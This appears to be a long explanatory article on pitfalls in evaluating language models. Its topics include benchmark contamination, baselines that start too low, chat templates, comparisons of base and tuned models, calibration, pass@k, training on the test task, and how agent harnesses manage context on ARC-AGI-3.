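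It is less clear whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B also memorized the answers. It correctly answered 53.6 percent of the cut-off problems, nearly the same share as it could complete, but it may have solved them in the normal way after restoring the missing text. Interconnects also describes evidence that the model stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which would fit training on many variants of the test problems better than training on the test itself.

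Contamination could also explain why a bare question works so well. Problems on web pages and in code repositories usually appear without chat markers, so the bare text most closely matches what the model memorized. The hypothesis about joined questions and answers predicts the same advantage, and both may be true. The answering rates can't distinguish the two explanations, because the 500 questions that Liu and colleagues used had also long been public.

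Wu and colleagues confirmed that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the base models' MATH-500 scores. They found that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning just restored the score it already had with greedy decoding and no template.

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions at random, such as a chain of ten operations on fractions and powers. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, rather than the model's strength at mathematics, explains the earlier gains.

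The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in kind as well as in novelty, and a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. New competition problems would be a better test. AIME 2025 comes close, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on it, although 30 questions is a small sample.

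*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorization inside the network and identified layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it classed a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve rather than memorized.

### Baselines that start too low

In a 2025 critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with official figures or standardized re-evaluations of the same model. Most of the reported scores were significantly too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when evaluated properly. The three researchers say ordinary settings would close the gap: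 the right format, better answer extraction, the recommended temperature, enough tokens and a few solved examples.

How to interpret Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500 depends heavily on its starting score, which *Spurious Rewards* reports as about 49 percent. Adding the gains from the paper's latest version to that score gives about 70 percent after training on random rewards and 78 percent after training on true ones. The table compares those two results with other published scores for the same base model.

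| Score of the base model | Gain from random rewards | Gain from true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 49, in *Spurious Rewards* | 21 | 29 |
| 64.3, in Hochlehnert and colleagues | 6 | 14 |
| 69.0, in Liu and colleagues, no template | 1 | 9 |

Against the highest baseline, random rewards have almost no effect, while true rewards still add 9 points. But the calculation assumes that a better test set-up would raise only the base model's score.

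A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the critique appeared as *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM…*, objected that the original gain would stand if the better set-up added the same 15 points to the trained model. The critics agreed that both versions should ideally be tested in the same way, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers provided insufficient evidence for their claims.

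The disagreement is about whether the set-up shifts both scores equally or interacts with training. An interaction is more likely for the template, because a model trained inside a template has already adapted to it and should gain less from having it removed. This fits Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which the score returned to its no-template level. Other faults, such as a grader that rejects certain notation, could easily affect both versions of the model equally.

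Some gains remain when the baseline is measured properly. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested base and trained models, using the same software for all of them and choosing settings for each one. They averaged ten runs on the small AIME tests and three on the larger tests. All the models below started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Version | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
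| Base | 64.3 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 34.9 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

The three models in the middle rows, all trained with reinforcement learning, gained between 12 and 15 points on MATH-500. Their Minerva Math scores, which rose from 17.3 to at least 30.1, are better evidence of a real improvement, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of that benchmark's problems from memory. Recovering the right format can't easily explain the whole rise either, since the base model reached only 21.3 on Minerva Math with the best of Liu and colleagues' four prompts.

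On AIME 2025, the three models hardly improved. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests. AIME 2025 may also be too hard and too short to show a modest gain, because the base model solved fewer than three of the 30 problems on average and its score varied by about 4 points between runs. But Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general Qwen2.5-7B model, improved from 0.0 to 15.7 on the same test. So reinforcement learning can raise scores on problems that the base model could not have memorized.

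Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models that other groups had made by further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model that was already good at answering. Most showed no significant improvement. The clear exception was DeepScaleR, which rose from 22.3 to 30.3 on AIME 2025. This pattern would be expected if better formatting made up part of the gains elsewhere, because a model that already replies in the expected form has little formatting left to improve.

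Averaging over repeated runs can also lower a reported score. Liu and colleagues reported that Oat-Zero-7B scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues' average was 28.0 percent, or a little over eight questions.

All of these studies used small open models and modest amounts of training. Interconnects notes that leading laboratories use far more computing power for post-training, and expects training on that scale to teach new behaviors. These studies do not show that recovery of format explains the gains of today's leading reasoning models.

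### Instructions and templates in tuned models

Tuned models, by contrast, seem to do better with the template. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template, the template with no added instruction, and the question alone. Models did best with the first, and instruction-tuned models consistently lost accuracy without a template. They recommend always using the proper template for instruction-tuned models.

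This test partly separates the effect of the instruction from that of the markers, unlike the comparison between the Qwen template and a bare question. The first two prompts differ only in the instruction, and the last two differ only in the template. A fourth prompt, with the instruction but no template, would have shown whether the markers change how well a model follows the instruction.

The test also provides little evidence about where to put an instruction. An evaluator can place the same sentence in the system prompt or in the user's message, and a model may give more weight to one than the other. A fair test would change only the sentence's position. System prompts in real products may also describe tools, set a tone or tell the model to refuse certain requests. Any of these could change a score in ways that testing a one-line request for careful mathematics doesn't reveal.

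Outside evaluators can usually run such tests on commercial models because they can write their own system prompt, but they usually can't test these models without a chat template, which the provider's software applies before the text reaches the model.

There is also an argument for removing the template. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the replies of 305 models to detect which were related, for example because one was a fine-tuned version of another. Removing the chat template from tuned models raised detection accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but this may be due to chance because repeated runs varied by about 5 points. The researchers still consider it fairer to compare base and tuned models through the same plain interface.

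This is consistent with the advice to use a template, because detecting a family resemblance is a different task from measuring capability. Identical text is useful for comparing how two sets of weights respond to the same input. But a test of how well a tuned model can solve problems should include the template, because the model's ordinary users always supply it.

In some measurements, the template changes the size of a difference between two versions without changing its direction. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on 5,120 pairs of responses from RewardBench. In each pair, one response is the preferred one. The models wrote nothing. Li calculated the average log probability per token that each model gave to the two responses, and used the results in two ways. Agreement is the share of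 pairs in which the preferred response scored higher. The margin is its average lead:

margin = average of [log P(preferred) / its tokens − log P(rejected) / its tokens]

Unlike agreement, the margin reflects the size of the lead. The table gives the tuned version's result minus the base version's, first with a plain prompt and then with the chat template.

| Model size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, template | Margin, plain | Margin, template |
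|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +1.0 points | +2.0 points | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 1.5B | +0.6 points | +1.5 points | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 3B | +3.0 points | +8.3 points | +0.10 | +0.32 |
| 7B | +4.4 points | +4.6 points | +0.15 | +0.47 |

The tuned model scored higher than the base model at every size with either prompt. For the 7B models, the template hardly affected the difference in agreement but roughly tripled the difference in margin. The tuned model's margin rose from 0.35 to 0.69 with the template, while the base model's rose from 0.20 to 0.22.

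The base model's stability is surprising because related models' scores dropped sharply on MATH-500 with a chat template. The scoring method may explain the difference. In Li's test, the base model only assigned probabilities to finished responses, so it could not lose points for continuing the question, failing to box its answer or failing to stop.

Li tested one family of models and reported no confidence intervals for the chat-template results. Even with the plain prompt, the intervals for the base and tuned versions overlap at the two smallest sizes, so there is good evidence that tuning made a difference only for the 3B and 7B models. For those models, the template affected how large the measured difference was but not its direction.

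## Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

In Li's tests, the tuned models outscored their base versions at every size. Other researchers have found that the base version can score higher, sometimes by 30 points. Neither result directly shows what a model learned in post-training, because post-training changes several things that can affect a test score.

| What changes | How it can affect the score |
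|---|---|
| Willingness to answer | A tuned model answers the photosynthesis question instead of adding another one |
| Format | It gives a letter or a boxed number on request, so the grader can find the answer |
| Habitual reasoning | It often works through a problem before answering |
| Variety | Its answers to one question resemble each other more, so extra tries help less |
| Refusals | It may decline a question on a dangerous subject, which the grader marks as wrong |
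| Calibration | Its probabilities may no longer match how often it is right |
| Familiarity | It has practiced tasks that resemble the test |

Even in tuned models, step-by-step reasoning depends on the prompt, so an evaluation that doesn't ask for it can underestimate what they can do. Munjal and colleagues tested tuned models on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, with and without a request to think step by step. The request raised Kimi-K2's score from 38.0 to 70.1 percent and Llama 3 70B's from 21.8 to 44.9 percent.

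### Calibration and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70 percent of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.7. A common measure sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b*, and *n* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

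Pretraining rewards calibration, but reinforcement learning may not. Suppose a model can't tell a group of two-option questions apart, and A is the right answer to 70 percent of them. If the model gives A a probability of *q*, pretraining in effect maximizes

0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is highest at *q* = 0.7. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer maximizes the expected reward instead:

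0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

This keeps rising until *q* = 1, when the model always answers A with complete confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. Its sampled answers were previously right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so its score has risen 12 points without any new knowledge. Real training rarely goes this far, but the example shows why higher accuracy can come with worse calibration and less variety.

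In the best-known case, OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on part of MMLU and that post-training made its calibration clearly worse. This is weak evidence about current assistants because it comes from a single model that is several years old.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models' probabilities match how common things are in the US population. For example, one question was whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. A model that had learned the national survey's results would give "yes" and "no" probabilities that match the shares of 16-year-olds who gave each answer. The researchers read the probabilities of the two option labels, rescaled them to add up to 1, and averaged over both orders of the options. In another version of the test, the model picked a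 percentage range from a list.

Their score compares the model's error with that of a strategy that needs no knowledge:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D(model) / D(baseline))

*D* adds up the gaps between the stated and true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline is the better of two strategies, always saying 50–50 or always giving the more common answer. Suppose the true share of "yes" is 20 percent. Always answering "no" gives the baseline *D* of 0.40. A model that puts "yes" at 45 percent has a *D* of 0.50 and scores 0, while one that puts it at 38 percent has a *D* of 0.36 and scores 10.

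Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions in five model families on 94 tasks, each combining several traits such as age, sex and income. The tuned version did at least as well overall as the base version in every family. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks and lowered it on a few, with the drops mostly in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining gives a model an accurate picture of the population, which tuning then distorts.

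It is much weaker evidence that tuning added knowledge. As the example shows, a small shift can raise a score above zero, and a tuned model may just be better at questions with labeled options. Plečko and colleagues conclude that tuning makes no substantial difference. No model did well on these tasks, with the best averages being 17 out of 100 with the option labels and 33 with the percentage ranges. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving the population average for every group would have scored 46.

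The benchmark compares a model's probabilities with facts about the population, not with the model's own accuracy, so it can't show whether tuning still harms calibration in the usual sense.

### What pass@k counts

A single answer per question can't show how varied a model's answers are. Researchers often use pass@k for this, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly *k* answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so the standard method draws a larger number, *n*, counts the correct ones, *c*, and calculates for each problem

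pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is therefore the probability that *k* answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. The evaluator averages the result over all problems. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

If 2 of 10 answers are correct, for instance, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed success rate of 20 percent gives 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

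Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of *k* matters. Model A has a 0.15 probability of solving any given problem on each try. Model B has a 0.95 probability per try on 60 percent of the problems and never solves the others.

| Tries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 57% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 96% | 60% |

Model A overtakes model B at six tries. B is still the better choice for someone who asks a question only once. But someone who can easily check answers, for example by running tests on a program, might prefer A and let it try 20 times. About three of A's 20 answers would be correct, and without such a check the user couldn't tell which.

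Allowing more tries also hides formatting failures. Model A might find the right solution 30 percent of the time but write only half of those solutions in a form the grader can read. That would lower its pass@1 to 15 percent but hardly affect its pass@20.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, 20 random guesses include the right answer 99.7 percent of the time. Pass@k is therefore useful only for tasks where a wrong method rarely produces a correct answer.

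### Twenty tries for base and tuned models

Munjal and colleagues used pass@20 to compare eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The table gives their GSM8K results in percent.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
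| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base version scored higher than the tuned version in seven of the eight pairs, by up to 32.7 points. Adding eight solved examples mostly closed the gap. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely on examples, while base models can reason without them.

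However, the tuned models' zero-shot scores seem to be a poor measure of reasoning. Kimi-K2, with 1 trillion parameters, solved fewer of these school problems than Qwen3-0.6B, yet it solved 94.2 percent of the competition problems in Math-500. The grader probably missed many correct answers because of the set-up, perhaps because the models wrote "18 dollars" instead of "18". Examples that showed the expected form would fix this, which fits the jump to 95.8 percent. Munjal and colleagues checked answers by hand only on Math-500, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

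The software also generated the 20 tries differently for the two versions. For the base models, it took the 20 most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. It sampled the tuned models' answers at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling, so here the power is 20. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The tuned models must often have written nearly the same answer 20 times, except where two tokens were almost tied.

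In effect, the study compared something close to pass@1 for the tuned models with a true pass@20 for the base models. The prompts and the methods of extracting answers also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to instruction tuning. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left identical sampling to future work.

On MedCalc without examples, the tuned version scored higher for Qwen3-8B (by 4.8 points) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (by 2.8). The base version scored higher in the other six pairs, by 6.1 to 33.1 points. But some of the base models' results look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B, which come from different developers, have scores identical to two decimal places in six of the seven categories. The two largest base leads depend on these scores. With one example in the prompt, both of these base models' scores dropped by more than 15 points, while the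 other six base models' scores rose.

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B with one example also has the same scores as the base version of Qwen3-8B with no examples. All eight base models have the same scores with and without the request to think step by step, which suggests that the researchers ran them once and used the results twice. If so, the comparison can't show that base models don't need the request.

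Luck may also explain some of the base models' lead. With one example in the prompt, the base version led in all eight pairs on risk, severity and diagnosis. Many of these clinical scores are small whole numbers. A common stroke-risk score, for instance, runs from 0 to 9, so 20 varied attempts have a good chance of hitting the right value. Even Qwen3-0.6B's base version got 93 percent on diagnosis without examples. On laboratory calculations, where a lucky guess is less likely, the tuned version led in three pairs, and the base version's largest lead was 8.6 points.

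Munjal and colleagues also argue that tuned models do poorly on unfamiliar problems. Kimi-K2's score fell from 94.2 to 76.3 percent on competition problems altered so that the usual method would fail. The paper gives no base-model scores for the altered problems, so the drop doesn't show that tuning made the models more brittle.

The study's most convincing result favors instruction tuning, which raised Math-500 scores under the Math-Verify grader from 33.6 to 64.2 percent for Llama 3 3B and from 70.2 to 81.8 percent for SmolLM-3B, even though the tuned models' attempts varied far less. The base models' lead elsewhere is weak evidence of better reasoning, and Plečko and colleagues found no such lead when they scored both versions the same way.

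### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a much fairer comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They tested the models before and after training with the same prompt, which had no solved examples, and the same temperature (0.6) and length limit (16,384 tokens).

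The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

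The earlier example with two options shows how this can happen. Before training, the model sometimes answers A and sometimes B, so with enough tries it gets every question right. Training makes it always answer A, which improves its accuracy on a single try. But it then scores 70 percent however many tries it gets, because B is the correct answer to the other 30 percent of questions.

The shared prompt can't explain the base models' lead with many tries. It was usually the one used in reinforcement learning, so it favored the trained models, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless replies. Such replies would lower the base models' scores mainly at small *k*. Some of the trained models' lead with one try therefore probably comes from fixing the format of replies, as in the studies of mismatched templates.

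Lucky guesses are a more serious concern, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck was not the main reason the models solved these problems.

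The pattern also held for programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance, and for mathematics with images. In both cases, however, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so these results compare two tuned models.

The trained model did worse than the base model partly because its output was less random. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it improved slightly but still trailed.

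They also make a stronger claim, that the base model could already produce all the reasoning the trained model uses. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. But this test used only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, which is too few for a claim about reasoning in general.

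Other kinds of post-training can expand what a model solves. One is distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of tries. A base model's pass@k is therefore not an upper limit on how well models trained from it can perform.

Much of the disagreement about these results is over what "capability" means. If it means reliable success, a base model that solves a problem once in 200 tries lacks the capability, and reinforcement learning that raises the rate to one in two adds it. If it means being able to solve the problem at all, one success in 200 is enough. Yue and colleagues state explicitly that they use pass@k to measure capability in this second sense, not practical usefulness.

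The results of Yue and colleagues don't show what larger or different training would do. They left open whether more training could make a model surpass its base, and raising the number of sampled solutions per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. The mathematics models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so their findings don't establish a limit for the leading reasoning models of 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position and claims that reinforcement learning can make a model surpass its base if the training problems follow a planned order, or curriculum. The best evidence for such a claim would be a model that reliably solves new problems on which its base model fails in thousands of tries.

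### Training on the test task

Base models can also differ in how much they were trained for the tasks that benchmarks test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. This differs from contamination with the test questions themselves. Developers may add instruction data to pretraining, as Qwen's did, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but a "base" model may therefore already have had some of the training that instruction tuning provides.

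They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point below which models only guess, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. On GSM8K, that lead was 19 points. On multiple-choice tests, it depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

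| Benchmark | Lead with lettered options | Lead with full answer texts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 points | Not significant |
| HellaSwag | 11 points | Not significant |

If the newer models had memorized the test questions or knew more facts, they should have kept at least some of their lead with full answer texts. The researchers conclude that these models are mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

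As a remedy, the researchers gave all 56 models the same practice, fine-tuning them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both. Older models improved most, and some rose from chance level to well above it. The researchers also recreated the gap by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning all the copies removed the lead.

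Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as make the task familiar, so equal scores after this remedy don't prove that the models were equally able before. The MMLU result with full answer texts is better evidence because it involved no extra training. The finding also applies only to models trained with equal computing power. Models trained with more still scored higher after the adjustment.

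Practice also affects the dispute over emergent abilities. The older models' MMLU scores rose above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining without practice, but at about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples. The jump in the original scores remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the model's probabilities, so all-or-nothing grading can't fully explain it.

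### Giving reasoning models the same practice

The remedy's effect depends on the fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

They propose a method that needs only one labeled example:

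1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Let it answer the benchmark's questions many times, without showing it the correct answers.
3. Reward whichever answer it gives most often to each question.

The last step helps when the model's most common answer is already right but reinforces the mistake when that answer is wrong. The choice of labeled example changed accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 1 point. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the benchmark and tested them on the other half, where the models scored almost as well.

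In published results, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel trained every version in this way, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent advantage, so distillation is again the exception. Wang and Heckel report a similar pattern for Llama models.

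Some of the 27-point difference may not have been real. Wang and Heckel took the base model's score from Liu and colleagues, whose results for that model depended heavily on the template. Qwen2.5-Math also improves when trained with almost any reward, even a random one, so it is unusually easy to bring up to the others' level.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their method is itself reinforcement learning, so the "base" model in the final comparison has had post-training too. In the experiment, most of the gain took little to produce, since one known answer was enough to start it. The gain may still be useful, because a person who uses the original base model doesn't get it.

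The same problem can affect tests in specialized fields. On MIMIC-CDM, a model must diagnose patients from their history, examination and test results. Wang and Heckel report that base models did poorly when tested directly but reached accuracy comparable to that of human doctors after the extra training. An evaluator who saw only the direct scores would have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

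### Which version to test

A base model is the right one to test for forecasting what more pretraining will achieve. But small models need full-answer scoring or equal practice, because otherwise they may score at chance and leave no trend to extrapolate. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' data, a simple curve based on computing power explained 63 percent of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores before practice and 95 percent after it. An unadjusted base score is also a poor predictor of which model will be best after post-training.

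To describe a product, an evaluator should test the tuned version that people use, with its own chat template and system prompt. The number of tries should match what a user gets, which is usually one, because someone who reads a single answer isn't helped if the base version could solve more problems in 200 tries.

Finding out what post-training added requires testing both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each needs a prompt that suits it, but both need the same sampling method and grader. Results at several values of *k* can then show whether the tuned model solves more problems or solves the same problems more often.

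Estimating an upper bound on risk also requires testing more than one version of a model. A base model has not been trained to refuse, and according to Plečko and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4 withheld its base version over safety concerns. It is appropriate to give the base model many attempts at each task, because an attacker who can check the results needs only one success. But its score is not an upper limit, since distillation from a stronger model can improve it further. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should therefore test the strongest tuned version as well and, where the weights are available, a version with extra training on the task.

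## Context management in long agent tasks

An evaluator who asks a model a single question controls nearly all of its context, but has much less control in an agent task, where the model acts, receives the result and acts again, perhaps hundreds of times. The evaluator's instructions soon become a small part of the context, and most of the rest is a record of the model's actions and the output from its tools or environment. Before each step, the harness keeps, shortens or drops parts of that record. Two evaluations that start with identical instructions can therefore give the same model very different prompts by the hundredth step.

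### One cycle of an agent task

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, models play unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying things. One cycle goes like this:

1. Act: the model reads its context and replies with one action, sometimes with coordinates. If a structured reply is invalid, the software asks again, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains.
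2. Observe: the game returns the new grid as text.
3. Append: the harness adds the action and the new grid to the history. It may also keep the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, or it may discard it.
4. Compact: if the history has grown too long, the harness shortens it.
5. Act again: the model chooses its next action from what is left.

Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, such as a summary, meant to preserve what the task still needs. A cruder method, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest messages. For example, a model might discover on its tenth move that red tiles open doors. After truncation deletes that move, the model still has the rule only if it also wrote it in a note that the harness keeps. Compaction loses the rule if the summary omits it.

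### Why GPT-5.6 Sol kept starting again

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the official harness.

After each action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, the chain of thought that OpenAI does not show to users. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every step. The harness also used rolling truncation once the history passed 175,000 characters.

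That limit leaves room for at most 42 full grids, because coordinates in the games run from 0 to 63 in each direction, giving 4,096 cells per grid, and each cell takes at least one character. Games can last far longer than 42 frames. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a note that Astra, a later OpenAI model, wrote at frame 708 of one game. By then, a model that could see only the last 42 frames would have lost 94 percent of the frames so far.

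OpenAI reran Sol with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of truncation. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. These scores measure the model's efficiency relative to people, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

The company tested its own model through its own interface and benefits from a higher score. But the fall in output tokens fits its explanation, because a model that retains its plan has less to work out before each move. The 25-point gain was measured with both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

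It also doesn't show that Sol is better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* might suggest it does. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent with the official harness on the Semi-Private set, a collection of unpublished games. Sol scored 38.3 percent with a different harness on the public games. Scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable, since Sol scored 13.3 percent on one and 7.8 percent on the other with the official harness.

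### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks.

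| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
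| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the two harnesses' best results, at different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort, so there is no fixed correction for the harness.

Astra's 62.7 percent is comparable with other models' scores on the Standard harness, such as 7.8 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which makes the newer model look 92 points better. On the same harness, the difference is about 55 points, which is still very large.

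Astra scored 99.9 percent when it kept its earlier reasoning, so it must be able to work out the rules and goals of nearly all these games. Its lower score on the Standard harness can't mean that it lacks this ability. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can choose what to write down. Astra was good at this and invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans, but its notes were evidently a poor substitute for the full reasoning. Small base models had a similar problem with lettered options.

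ARC Prize also compared Astra's efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96.0 percent of levels. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer harness for comparing Astra with humans.

It is poorly suited to ranking strong models. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort level, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. The Standard scores are more spread out, but small differences among them may be due to chance. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so readers can't tell from the table whether Astra really plays better with no reasoning than with a little.

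### Coding and cyberattack tests

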